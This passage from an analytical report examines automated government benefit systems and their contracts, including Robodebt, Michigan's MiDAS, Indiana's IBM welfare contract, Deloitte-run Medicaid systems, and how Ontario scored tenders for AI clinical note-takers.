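From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, it had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

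Monitoring was poor too. The department said about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. Both sides were counting every debt the department raised as correct, so the student's false debt of A$3,250 would have counted as a success. The next version of the scheme brought back a manual step before averaging, and about 48% of its letters led to no debt. The increase suggests that many of the earlier debts would have been dropped after a closer check, although the department had also changed other parts of the process.

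### Eight warnings

Officials had many chances to discover that the scheme was inaccurate or unlawful. The table draws on a summary of the commission's findings that the Attorney-General's Department wrote and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released. The Department of Social Services, which appears in several rows, was responsible for benefits law and policy.

| Date | Warning | What officials did |
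|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Human Services found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand | Human Services pressed on with development |
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | Human Services removed references to averaging from the proposal |
| May–June 2015 | About 60% of people in the pilot did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed | A manager stopped a written briefing on the results from going to the head of Human Services |
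| March 2017 | A tribunal decided that averaging was unlawful | Human Services did not appeal, and continued averaging |
| Mid-2017 | The consultancy PwC drafted a critical report | The head of Human Services decided that PwC should not deliver it |
| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised that averaging was not permissible | Social Services left the advice in draft |
| March 2019 | Government solicitors advised that averaging could not establish a debt for someone with uneven income | Human Services took five months to put the question to the Solicitor-General |
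| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General gave similar advice | The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November |

The 95% figure was a good reason to test further before anyone promised savings. It does not mean that 95% of people owed nothing, since some of the differences may have been small.

It also came before the savings were in the budget, as did the first legal advice, so the need to fill a budget gap cannot explain why officials disregarded them. The prospect of savings seems to have been reason enough to do so. Staff knew what the government wanted, and the commission concluded that the measure moved forward before its designers thought it was ready because of pressure to find savings for the 2015-16 budget.

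Once the savings were in the budget, the pressure to deliver them became harder to resist. The commission found that the software had many faults when it went into full operation, but the focus on savings and on keeping promises meant "it was never an option to stop". In December 2016, as complaints mounted, the government extended the scheme to three more years of earnings. The wider package of welfare savings contributed significantly to its plan for a balanced budget. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, improved parts of the system in early 2017, including by adding the manual step. The commission accepted that he felt bound by Cabinet's decision to use averaging, but found that he could still have investigated the problem and raised it with his colleagues.

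### How officials handled the legal advice

In February 2015, officials told Morrison in writing that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that they should develop it and work on the legal changes. By March, the submission to the cabinet committee no longer mentioned averaging. It said that no legislation was needed and that the way the department assessed income would stay the same, which was false.

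Asking parliament for the change would have been awkward, because parliament would have had to rewrite retrospectively the rules under which people had already received and spent benefits. The commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had apparently changed. It also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, then head of Human Services, stayed silent although she knew that the submission was misleading and that the government could not achieve the savings without averaging. Campbell told the commission that her silence was an oversight.

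The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, began to examine the scheme in early 2017. Social Services obtained a new opinion from an in-house lawyer, who wrote that averaging was acceptable as a last resort but cited no law to support this. Officials gave the Ombudsman this opinion and withheld the one from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, they handed it over but falsely claimed that Human Services had since adjusted the process to address the lawyers' concerns.

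The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system had many technical problems but raised accurate debts from the information available. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. This outside review prolonged the harm because the Ombudsman depended on the departments for evidence and they withheld it. Two years later, Human Services persuaded the Ombudsman to remove a section about legality from a follow-up report.

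Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. Several people persuaded the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to set aside their debts because averaging could not prove what they had earned. Human Services followed the tribunal's orders in those cases and otherwise ignored the decisions. Although it disagreed with them, it did not appeal, so no higher tier of the tribunal considered the question. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other people could not easily learn that they might win too. Appeals can therefore help the few people who make them while the agency keeps making the same mistake.

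Two women went to the Federal Court in 2019 to challenge debts calculated from averaged income. Human Services recalculated the first woman's debt, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on averaging. The second case settled that November, with the court declaring that averaged income was not enough to establish a debt. The government closed the scheme altogether in June 2020.

### The bill

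| Robodebt, 2014-15 to 2021-22 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Savings in the budget, including later extensions | A$4,772 million |
| Savings delivered | A$406 million |
| Cost of setting up, running and winding back the scheme | A$971 million |
| Net cost | A$565 million |

The scheme delivered less than 9% of the savings that governments had budgeted. It was supposed to replace staff, but its website worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in many temporary workers to deal with enquiries, which accounted for part of the extra cost.

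From 2020, the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. In November 2020, it settled a class action for A$112 million on the day the trial was due to begin. The royal commission later uncovered evidence the claimants did not have when they settled, and their lawyers reopened the case.

The government agreed to a second settlement in 2025, and a Federal Court judge approved it on 23 June 2026. SBS News (2026), in *Robodebt victims share in millions*, reports that the settlement is worth A$548.5 million and that about 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it in compensation. That is an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The two settlements make up only about A$660 million of that, so the total must also include refunds or cancelled debts.

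The payments are due before the end of 2026. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that ministers planned a law to keep the money from counting as income, which could otherwise have reduced people's benefits. The company that financed the class action has appealed over its own share, according to *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026).

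These sums leave out much of the harm. The commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who died by suicide, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths. Some staff who answered the phones were also badly affected. One heard callers attempt suicide and was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

### Was the savings target to blame?

The savings target largely explains the missing human checks, because the predicted savings depended on removing them. It also helps explain the silence about averaging, but the commission had to infer the motives for that silence from emails and testimony, and some of the people involved disputed its conclusions.

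It found other causes too. Ministers had spoken as if welfare fraud were common, though the evidence showed it was minuscule. Human Services was reluctant to share its plans with Social Services, and staff feared giving their superiors bad news. The two officials who developed the idea were not lawyers and had misread a provision that allowed averaging in narrow circumstances. Even without a savings target, a government with the same attitudes might have treated claimants badly, but it would have had less reason to automate so much so quickly.

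The commission referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption agency, the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The agency's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026), concludes that two senior officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct, in both cases deception rather than bribery. One misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 budget submission, and the other misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The agency cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

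Robodebt shows that this kind of failure does not require a vendor. Nobody at Human Services earned a percentage of the debts. Hart and colleagues expect public employees to cut less than contractors, but their model leaves out an official's fear of disappointing a minister. Private companies had supporting roles, collecting debts and supplying temporary staff. PwC identified some of the problems, but its client decided not to receive the report.

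The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments attach relevant legal advice to budget proposals, record the assumptions behind expected savings and show the finance department their data. The anti-corruption agency says the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process. Under these rules, cabinet ministers would probably have seen the lawyers' doubts in 2015. But the rules do not require departments to pilot a system before the budget counts its savings, so a well-documented but untested estimate could still become a savings target.

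### MiDAS: fraud findings by computer

Before it bought MiDAS, Michigan had a financial reason to look harder for fraud. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported state auditors' estimate that mistakes and fraud at the state's unemployment office had cost $260 million. The office had failed to catch overpayments while struggling with a surge of claims during the recession.

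In 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired Fast Enterprises to design and run the new system. Kim and Kesari give the contract's value as $47 million in one passage and $52 million in another. They found no meaningful provisions in the contract for algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent audits.

MiDAS decided both whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The agency said its employees would start double-checking the findings in autumn 2015, about two years after the system began making them. State auditors reported the following April that the agency still needed to explain better to people why it had accused them. Some innocent people had been fined tens of thousands of dollars.

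Kim and Kesari give a false-positive rate of 93%, which appears to mean that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, not that MiDAS accused 93% of honest claimants. They don't describe the cases behind the figure, and it is hard to reconcile with their two counts of people wrongly accused, "more than 34,000" and 40,000. MiDAS may have accused about 40,000 people, of whom 34,000 were innocent. The error rate would then be 85%, and the 93% would have to come from a different set of cases.

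The difference matters little for judging the agency's monitoring, because even at the lower rate, a check of 20 randomly chosen findings would have turned up about 17 mistakes. An audit clause in the contract might have prompted such a check, as Kim and Kesari argue, but the agency could also have asked its own staff to read 20 files.

The evidence that a savings target caused the failures is much weaker for MiDAS than for Robodebt. The 2011 audit suggests a motive, but it does not show that Michigan had budgeted savings from MiDAS or left out human checks to achieve them. Penalties may have added to the motive, because a fraud finding can bring in more money than an ordinary overpayment. The fraud penalties imposed on regular state claims rose from $36,756 in 2018 to about $12.5 million in 2023, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) attributed largely to its new approach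 to fraud. These figures do not show what the state gained from false accusations between 2013 and 2015.

Poor programming is another possible cause. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that a later state audit, covering 20 months, found that the agency had set about half of its fraud penalties too low and might have missed another $840 million. The auditors said the agency had not programmed MiDAS correctly. An agency interested only in revenue would have had good reason to fix that fault, so the earlier false accusations may also have come partly from careless design and testing. However, the audit does not cover the years when most of those accusations occurred.

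A class action over the false accusations ended in a $20 million settlement, or less than $600 each if 34,000 people shared it equally. The state chose Deloitte to build a replacement, called uFACTS, at a projected cost of about $78 million over ten years. Kim and Kesari date the replacement to 2022, but that was evidently the year of the contract, because in December 2023 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still described the old system as due for replacement.

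The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023) that the new system will give it easier access to its own data. This could make wrongful fraud findings easier to detect if staff have time to look for them. But Kim and Kesari found no meaningful provisions for bias testing or independent audits in the Deloitte contract either.

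## Do performance targets in contracts protect the people affected?

An agency that wants more protection than Michigan had can write standards into the contract and pay the vendor less if it misses them. Indiana tried this in 2006, when it hired IBM to automate much of its welfare administration. The contract included penalties for inaccurate decisions, but only after the new system covered the whole state. Indiana ended the contract before that happened, so the penalties never took effect.

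### How a performance-based contract works

The agency chooses performance indicators, sets a threshold for each, and decides what happens if the vendor misses it. The table gives invented terms for a vendor that earns $1 million a month for processing benefit applications.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance indicator | Percentage of applications decided within 45 days |
| Threshold | 95% |
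| Deduction | $20,000 for each month below the threshold |
| Bonus | $10,000 for each month at 98% or more |
| Corrective action plan | Due after three months below the threshold |
| Termination | The agency may end the contract after six months below the threshold |

US contracts often call the deductions liquidated damages. Both sides agree on the sums in advance as an estimate of the agency's loss, so they don't have to argue about what each late decision cost. As with Stockholm's capped fines on ambulance firms, accepting the deductions can cost the vendor less than meeting the target. A vendor that needs $50,000 of extra staff a month to meet this deadline saves $30,000 a month by missing it. The agency then has to rely on its right to end the contract, which is hard to use if nobody else can process the applications.

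Speed is easy to measure because the computer already records when an application arrives and when someone decides it. Calls and completed cases are just as easy to count. To measure how many decisions are correct, someone has to redo them. If about 5% of refusals are wrong, the agency would have to re-examine around 1,800 randomly chosen refusals to estimate the rate to within one percentage point, which at an hour each is about a year's work for one person. The reviewer would also have to contact applicants, because a refusal for a missing payslip looks correct on file even if the vendor lost the payslip.

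Whether people can use the appeals process is even harder to measure. A low number of appeals may mean that decisions are good, or that people can't get through on the phone. The success rate of appeals is ambiguous too, as the dispute over DWP's 80% figure showed. An agency could ask a sample of refused applicants whether they understood the reason and knew how to challenge it, but few vendors would willingly let their pay depend on the answers.

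A deadline can give a vendor a financial reason to refuse applications wrongly. Suppose 10,000 applications reach their 45-day limit in a month. The vendor has decided 9,300, and each of the other 700 lacks one document. If staff keep trying to get the missing documents, the vendor scores 93% and loses $20,000. If they refuse 200 of the 700 for incomplete paperwork, it scores 95% and keeps the money. When someone who was refused applies again, the 45-day limit starts over.

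### Indiana's contract with IBM

In *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation*, the Indiana Supreme Court's ruling on the state's contract with IBM, Justice David (2016) recounts that Governor Mitch Daniels called the state's welfare system the worst in America. Daniels wanted people to apply online or through a call centre instead of meeting a caseworker, and he wanted decisions made centrally rather than in county offices. The system used workflow automation, not machine learning, to handle scanned documents and move applications through the process.

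Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and its partners on 27 December 2006, partly to lower administrative costs. A trial court later counted "significant administrative cost savings" among the benefits the state had received, but the Supreme Court's ruling gives no dollar figure for expected or achieved savings.

The contract ran to more than 160 pages, plus 44 exhibits, schedules and appendices. It attached money to four kinds of standard.

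| Standard | What it covered | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Service levels | Accuracy, with stricter limits on errors than before, and bonuses as well as penalties | Only once the system was running statewide |
| Key performance indicators | Mainly how quickly IBM processed cases | Some began early, by agreement |
| Transition milestones | Progress in introducing the system | During the rollout |
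| Federal penalties | Fines from the federal government | If the federal government imposed any |

The contract also listed eight broader tests of IBM's work, including audits, accurate reports and the state's satisfaction. A separate list of policy objectives included accurate, timely decisions and easier access to services, but under another clause these objectives could not add to IBM's obligations.

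There was a case for delaying the accuracy penalties, because it would have been hard to tell who was responsible for an error while old and new procedures ran side by side. But a new system is likely to make the most mistakes in its first months, so the delay removed the penalties when applicants most needed them.

Problems appeared immediately in the first 12 counties. The call centre struggled, applications were late, and staff did not follow procedures. The state still extended the system until it covered 59 of Indiana's 92 counties.

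### Refusals for "failure to cooperate"

The ACLU, a civil liberties group whose Indiana branch sued the state, says the welfare agency asked people for as many as 20 to 30 documents, such as bank statements and utility bills. If one was missing, the agency refused the application and sent a letter, sometimes to the wrong address, saying the person had "failed to cooperate".

According to the Indianapolis Business Journal, the agency argued that its letters were adequate because each contained a code for the general problem, such as failure to verify income, and staff had usually told applicants earlier which documents they needed. But the code did not show whether the missing document was a pay stub or a tax form. An appeals court saw "no great burden" in naming the missing document.

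In March 2012, the Indiana Supreme Court agreed in *Perdue v. Gargano* (Dickson, 2012) that the letters did not explain enough. It also held that the agency could refuse food stamps to an applicant who really did fail to cooperate, so the state could keep its rule as long as it told people what was missing.

A refusal for a missing document also completes a case, so it could have helped IBM meet its deadlines, as in the invented example. The court that ruled on IBM's contract did not find that this happened. IBM consistently missed some of its timeliness targets, so any such refusals were not enough to prevent that.

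### IBM's defence

In March 2009, the state sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits, misfiled documents, high staff turnover and letters that never reached people. IBM replied that the contract had no measure for many of the items. It agreed to work on them anyway, and the two sides settled on a corrective action plan in July. Federal officials then complained to the state that people were losing benefits inappropriately and not receiving proper notice of their right to appeal.

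That September, Indiana decided to move decisions back to local offices and restore more face-to-face contact. It asked IBM to run this hybrid system, but the two couldn't agree on a price. In October the state announced that it would end the contract in December 2009. It had paid IBM more than $437 million. Each side sued the other the following May.

IBM argued that it had done most of what the contract required. Officials had praised the project in 2008, and one gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey. A recession had more than doubled Indiana's unemployment rate, floods had interrupted the rollout, and the state had expanded the work 11 times. IBM had paid the liquidated damages for the deadlines it missed. It also argued that the real problem was the loss of face-to-face meetings, which had been the state's idea.

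The trial judge largely accepted this in July 2012, ruling that IBM had substantially performed the contract. He rejected the state's claim and brought the amount the state owed IBM to $52 million. "Neither party deserves to win this case," he said, blaming "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition" (Law360, 2012).

In 2016, the Indiana Supreme Court reversed the ruling on IBM's performance. It held that IBM's repeated failures together were serious enough to justify ending the contract, although no single failure was. IBM's executives had admitted that the state had reason to be dissatisfied in 2009. IBM had never used the contract's procedures to adjust its obligations in response to the recession or the floods, and the state had already paid it extra for a surge in applications to a new health plan.

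The court also held that paying liquidated damages did not excuse the missed deadlines, because the contract expressly preserved the state's right to terminate. This helps other buyers because it means a vendor can't treat deductions as the price of poor service. But the state benefited from a broadly worded contract. If the contract had allowed termination only for missed financial indicators, IBM's objection that many of the 36 problems had no matching measure would have been stronger.

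In 2017, a trial court awarded Indiana $128 million against IBM, less $49.8 million the state owed the company, leaving about $78 million (Court of Appeals of Indiana, 2020). IBM said it had worked "diligently and invested significant resources" (Associated Press, 2017), and it appealed. Indiana's Supreme Court upheld the award in 2019. By then, the state's lawyers said IBM owed $96 million with interest, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Supreme Court reduces interest for IBM in dispute with state*.

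Most of the award, $125 million, was for direct losses from the breach. One judge dissented on this part, objecting that the calculation treated the system in the contract as essentially the same as the more expensive hybrid that replaced it (Indiana Office of Court Services, 2019). None of the money compensated families who had lost benefits. The threat of damages may make vendors more careful, but this dispute lasted a decade after the contract ended.

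### Tennessee's Medicaid system

Many states pay vendors to build and run the software that determines who qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Deloitte, a consulting company, has the largest share of this work. Pradhan and Liss (2024) found in *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors* that 25 states with a total of 53 million Medicaid enrollees had hired it.

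Tennessee is one of them. Deloitte built its system, TEDS, which started in 2019. TEDS applies written rules rather than machine learning. It can decide whether people qualify without human intervention, and often approves applications overnight. A group of enrollees sued the state in 2020. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled largely in their favor.

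The court found that programming errors and design defects kept TEDS from consistently checking every route to eligibility. For instance, some people who had received federal disability payments could keep their coverage under special rules, but the system did not reliably load the information needed to apply those rules. This violated disability law as well as Medicaid law.

One mother, DiJuana Davis, lost coverage for herself and five children because the state merged her records with another family's when it moved them into TEDS. The two families had the same case number in the old system. TEDS sent her letters to the wrong address and ended the family's coverage when she did not reply. She then had to miss an operation the state had already approved. A speed indicator would not have caught this mistake, because the system made the decision promptly.

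The letters made decisions hard to contest. Until December 2022, every termination letter cited a 95-page set of rules instead of the specific rule behind the decision. More than 179,000 people received these letters. The official in charge of eligibility admitted that federal law required a specific citation, but said the state had put other system changes first. The letters also didn't tell people that their coverage could be restored and backdated if they sent their documents up to 90 days late. The official said that mentioning this might encourage people to delay.

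Some people who appealed did not get a hearing, because the state closed appeals that it decided did not raise a "valid factual dispute". Carlissa Caudill, who had advanced lung disease, lost coverage for two months after the state closed her appeal on this ground, although she had been eligible all along.

The court rejected some of the enrollees' claims, including one that the state had no system at all for accommodating disabled people. Deloitte was not a defendant, and a state official had the final say on the design, so the ruling is evidence of what went wrong with the service but not of how much was Deloitte's fault.

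After the ruling, the court ordered both sides to try mediation, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*, a page by lawyers for the enrollees. If mediation failed, the court would hold a hearing on what the state had to change. The court had put off deciding whether Tennessee could afford the changes. Deloitte's contract has grown from $823 million in 2024 to $1.12 billion over a decade, according to NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, published in July 2026.

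### Who pays to fix a mistake?

Deloitte says it repairs defects at no charge but bills for changes that a state requests. This is sensible if both sides agree on what a defect is. KFF Health News' *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* describes a disagreement in Florida. The state had extended Medicaid coverage after childbirth from two months to 12, but a state employee testified that the system had gone back to two. A Deloitte manager said he did not believe this was a defect, although the company had fixed it without charging. He thought a different fault might have caused some mothers to lose coverage.

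In Kentucky, an error blocked a woman's online application after she lost coverage in 2023. The state called the problem a "limitation of the system" and ordered a change that cost $522,455 and took more than 3,500 hours. Tennessee says it would never pay to fix a vendor's errors. The state's maximum budget for change orders quadrupled in four years, to $417 million. Officials attribute the increase to modernisation and new federal rules.

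Contracts also limit how much work a state can order. Florida set aside 12,600 hours a year for changes. When enrollees sued over its confusing termination letters, Deloitte estimated that rewriting them would take 28,000 hours. It later proposed a narrower version that would take 12,000 hours, just under the annual limit. The manager acknowledged that extra hours meant more revenue for Deloitte.

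At the rate Kentucky paid, about $150 an hour, the full rewrite would have cost around $4.2 million, although Florida's rate may differ. The federal government normally pays 90% of the cost of developing these systems and 75% of the cost of running them, so Florida's share would have been roughly $1 million or less. In the year to March 2024, Florida ended coverage for 497,918 people because of their income and had not reinstated them by the end of that period, according to WUSF (2026).

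A federal judge ruled in January 2026 that Florida's letters to Medicaid enrollees were unconstitutional. The National Health Law Program, whose lawyers represented the enrollees, reports in *Major Medicaid Victory in Florida* that the state had known about the problems for years but had cited the cost and complexity of changing its computer system. Florida produced corrected letters fairly quickly once the court ordered it to send them. In July, WGCU (2026) reported that the permanent repair was still unfinished.

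An appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November. Venkatasubban (2026), in *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*, writes that Florida must now tell people which income figures it used before it ends their coverage. The contract had not secured this protection, and hundreds of thousands of people had received the old letters before a court ordered the change.

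### New systems for the Medicaid work requirements

States are now buying large changes to the same systems. A 2025 federal law requires many adults on Medicaid in 42 states and Washington, D.C., to prove that they work, volunteer or study for 80 hours a month, unless they are exempt. The rule takes effect by January 2027. The table gives vendors' early cost estimates for these changes and the costs Kentucky reported, all from KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*. The estimates cover different work, so they do not show which vendor is cheapest.

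| State | Vendor | Cost | Work included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Accenture | $20.3 million | Work requirements and other Medicaid changes |
| Illinois | Deloitte | At least $12 million | Mostly changes for the new law |
| Wisconsin | Deloitte | About $10 million | Medicaid work requirements and food stamps |
| Vermont | Optum | $1.8 million | Assessing and adding the new restrictions |
| Kentucky | Deloitte | $1.6 million | First changes only |

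In January 2026, ten vendors promised the federal government $600 million in discounts and free services. Fierce Healthcare's *10 Medicaid vendors pledge $600M in discounted, free services* reports that states had expected to pay $3 million to $10 million each. Even at $10 million each, the total for all affected places would be $430 million, so the promised savings must include something beyond those estimates, such as later years or work priced at higher rates. Vermont could not use Optum's discounted product without moving to a new system. Several other states would not say whether they had received a discount.

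The vendors charge fixed fees or bill for their work, so they do not earn more when someone loses coverage, but the states save money. Wisconsin estimates that 63,000 people could lose Medicaid under the work requirements, which would save $532.6 million in a year, or about $8,450 per person. If one in ten of them were entitled to stay, about $53 million of the savings would come from wrongly denying people coverage, almost nine times Deloitte's estimate for the Medicaid part of the work.

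Nearly two-thirds of adults on Medicaid already have jobs, so many of those who lose coverage may be people whose work or exemption the system failed to identify. Michigan's system already failed to register that Marie Noon, who has a severe form of arthritis, was disabled. The state refused her application in September 2025 and did not approve it until January. Deloitte told NPR it had found no fault that routinely caused such refusals, and Michigan said it knew of no systemic problem.

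The rules are also still changing. In October 2026, a court struck down the federal definition of "medical frailty", which affects who is exempt from Medicaid work requirements (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Judge strikes down CMS ‘medical frailty’ policy for Medicaid work requirements*). States that had already programmed the definition may have to order another change and would have about two months to test it. A fixed fee would protect a state from some extra costs, but it carries the usual risk that the vendor skimps on testing.

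### What the indicators left out

The performance indicators in effect under Indiana's contract mainly protected people from delay. The contract also covered accuracy, but it postponed the penalties for inaccuracy until it was too late. HMRC's contract with Concentrix penalised inaccurate decisions from the start.

Indiana's contract with IBM did much less to protect people's ability to contest decisions. As the Supreme Court describes them, none of the state's four financial standards measured whether people could understand a refusal or get a fair hearing. IBM might have had to pay for problems with the state's letters, but only if federal officials had found the problems and fined the state.

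The standards also did not compare errors between groups, and an overall accuracy target would not reveal any difference. In Tennessee, about 80% of enrollees qualify under the income rules for children, pregnant women and parents. A system that decided all of their cases correctly but got one in ten of the others wrong would be 98% accurate, and most of the people it failed would be old or disabled.

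Less is public about the performance indicators in the newer Medicaid contracts. KFF Health News' reporting covers their prices, limits on hours and arrangements for repairs, but mentions no target for wrongful refusals or understandable letters, though some contracts may include one. The clearest protection in the reporting is the promise to fix defects for free, which depends on somebody finding the defect. When Tennessee's system put people in the wrong households, the state could not identify them, so it waited for them to appeal or reapply.

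## What do tenders and contracts ask vendors to provide?

When Florida considered rewriting its confusing Medicaid letters, Deloitte estimated that the work would take 28,000 hours. Asking for clear letters in the tender (the document that invites vendors to bid) would probably have been cheaper. Whether vendors offer safeguards like this depends partly on how officials score the bids.

### How scoring can penalise safeguards

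Suppose an agency awards up to 60 points for price and 5 for safeguards, and all bidders score the same on everything else. The cheapest bid gets the full 60 points for price, and every other bid gets 60 times the lowest price, divided by its own price. One vendor offers a system without safeguards for £9 million. Another asks for £10 million and includes error checks for each group of claimants, clear decision letters and staff to investigate complaints.

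| | £9 million bid | £10 million bid |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 60 | 54 |
| Safeguards | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 60 | 59 |

The vendor with full safeguards loses by one point. To win, it would have to charge less than £9.82 million, because at that price it would earn 55 points for price and 5 for safeguards. If its other costs and its profit match its rival's, it can spend at most about £0.82 million on safeguards. Against a cheaper rival with no safeguards, the limit is

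largest extra price = L × S / (W − S)

where L is the lowest price, W is the number of points for price and S is the number for safeguards. If price counted for 30 points instead of 60, the limit would rise to £1.8 million and the £10 million bid would win.

The limit falls sharply if the people scoring the bids can't tell real safeguards from promises. If the £9 million vendor gets four of the five points for a persuasive page about fairness, without spending anything on safeguards, its rival can charge only about £0.15 million more and still win.

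The bias would be harder to overcome if the agency scored promised savings instead of price. In the appeals example, the better appeals route reduced booked savings from £18.8 million to £16.4 million by returning money to people entitled to it. Under the same proportional rule, a vendor offering that route would earn 52 points for savings and 5 for safeguards, and would lose to a vendor offering the weaker route even if the better one cost nothing to provide.

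### Ontario's AI note-takers

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) gives the full scoring for a tender by Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency. The tender was for a list of approved AI note-takers for doctors and other health workers. These systems listen to conversations with patients and write the medical notes, using generative AI rather than written rules. They don't decide who receives care, but a wrong note can lead to the wrong treatment.

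Vendors declared that their systems met basic requirements. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points and approved those with at least 371.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Data privacy and legal controls | 120 | 83 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Format of the notes, including conversations with several speakers | 47 | 43 |
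| Ease of use, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

Accuracy made up 4% of the score and bias controls 2%, while 30% depended on factors such as local partnerships and the location of the vendor's headquarters. No criterion had its own minimum score, so a vendor could score zero for accuracy, bias controls and security and still get up to 407 points, more than enough for approval. A vendor with no presence in Ontario could get at most 371, even with full marks for everything else.

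To test accuracy, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated appointments, and medical professionals checked the notes. Twelve of the 20 approved systems recorded the wrong drug. Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the tests. All 20 made at least one of these mistakes, so requiring flawless notes would have excluded them all. But Supply Ontario could have set a lower bar, such as rejecting any system that recorded the wrong drug.

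The test may even have made the systems look better than they are. Vendors produced the notes without a live demonstration, so they could have run the recordings several times and picked the best result. They did sign a statement that they had not edited the notes.

Supply Ontario asked vendors only to describe their bias controls. They didn't have to provide test results showing, for example, how well their systems understood patients with different accents. The average score of 6 out of 10 is therefore based on what vendors wrote about fairness, and may be a poor measure of how their systems treat patients.

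The Auditor General of Ontario recommended giving more weight to security, accuracy and bias. Supply Ontario disagreed, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together gave them enough weight. But vendors in this tender could pass the first stage just by stating that they met the requirements. This weakens Supply Ontario's argument, which could otherwise be a good one because a vendor can't make up for failing a mandatory requirement by scoring well elsewhere. Supply Ontario did agree to introduce minimum scores and to ask for bias test results in future tenders.

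The largest share of the points went to vendors' ties to the province. Price was only one part of a category worth 5%, so it can't explain the low weightings. An agency can therefore neglect safeguards without a savings target if it values another goal more.

### What ends up in the contract

A vendor's promises in a tender matter little if the agency can't enforce them. Kim and Kesari sorted 3,771 provisions from 215 AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah to find out what agencies get in writing. The last column of the table converts their percentages into approximate numbers.

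| Type of provision | Examples | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | Events outside the vendor's control, who pays if someone sues | 77% | 2,900 |
| Transparency | Audit rights, duties to report | 5.3% | 200 |
| Cybersecurity | Encryption, access controls, notice of data breaches | 3.0% | 113 |
| Fairness and accountability | Non-discrimination, bias testing | 2.4% | 91 |

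The remaining 12% or so belongs to none of these groups. Kim and Kesari describe what each group covers, but not how they classified the provisions, whether people or software did the sorting, or how they handled borderline cases. Their research is still in progress, so the percentages may change.

Fairness provisions are scarce, even allowing for some misclassification. There are 91 across 215 contracts, so even if no contract had more than one, more than half would have none. Some of those contracts may not need one, since states also buy AI for tasks like extracting information from documents.

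The shares do not measure how well the contracts protect people, though. If a contract has 20 provisions and the only one on fairness lets the agency withhold payment until the vendor fixes a disparity between groups, the fairness share is 5%. Adding 20 provisions about insurance and invoices would cut that share to 2.5% without weakening the protection. A vague promise to value fairness would also count as one provision, even if it were as unenforceable as the policy objectives in Indiana's contract with IBM.

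Some boilerplate may protect people more than a provision with "fairness" in its title. Kim and Kesari class indemnification clauses, which settle who pays if someone sues, as boilerplate. But *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes a city official who negotiated such clauses with AI vendors and wanted to know whether the vendor would pay if someone sued the city over bias. A vendor that had agreed to pay would have a financial reason to test for bias.

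An audit right can also cover the wrong risk. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) collected the state contracts behind some of Kim and Kesari's other figures. EPIC's *Outsourced & Automated* (2023) reproduces a clause that let Michigan inspect how the vendor of MiDAS protected data. An inspector could have found the data secure while the system was accusing innocent people of fraud.

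How the vendor delivers the system also affects how well an agency can monitor it. The housing authority in Washington, D.C., pays RentGrow for automated checks on prospective tenants, at $5 for a credit check, $18 for a criminal records search, $3 for court records and $1 for rental payment history. The authority receives the reports but has no direct access to the process that produces them. EPIC points out that the authority would have no easy way to investigate if that process often confused people with the same name. Arizona's contract with Accenture for a benefits system gives the state more control. The system runs in the state's own cloud account, and Accenture has to keep a training version up to date so that state employees can learn how the system works, though they would still need time to look for errors.

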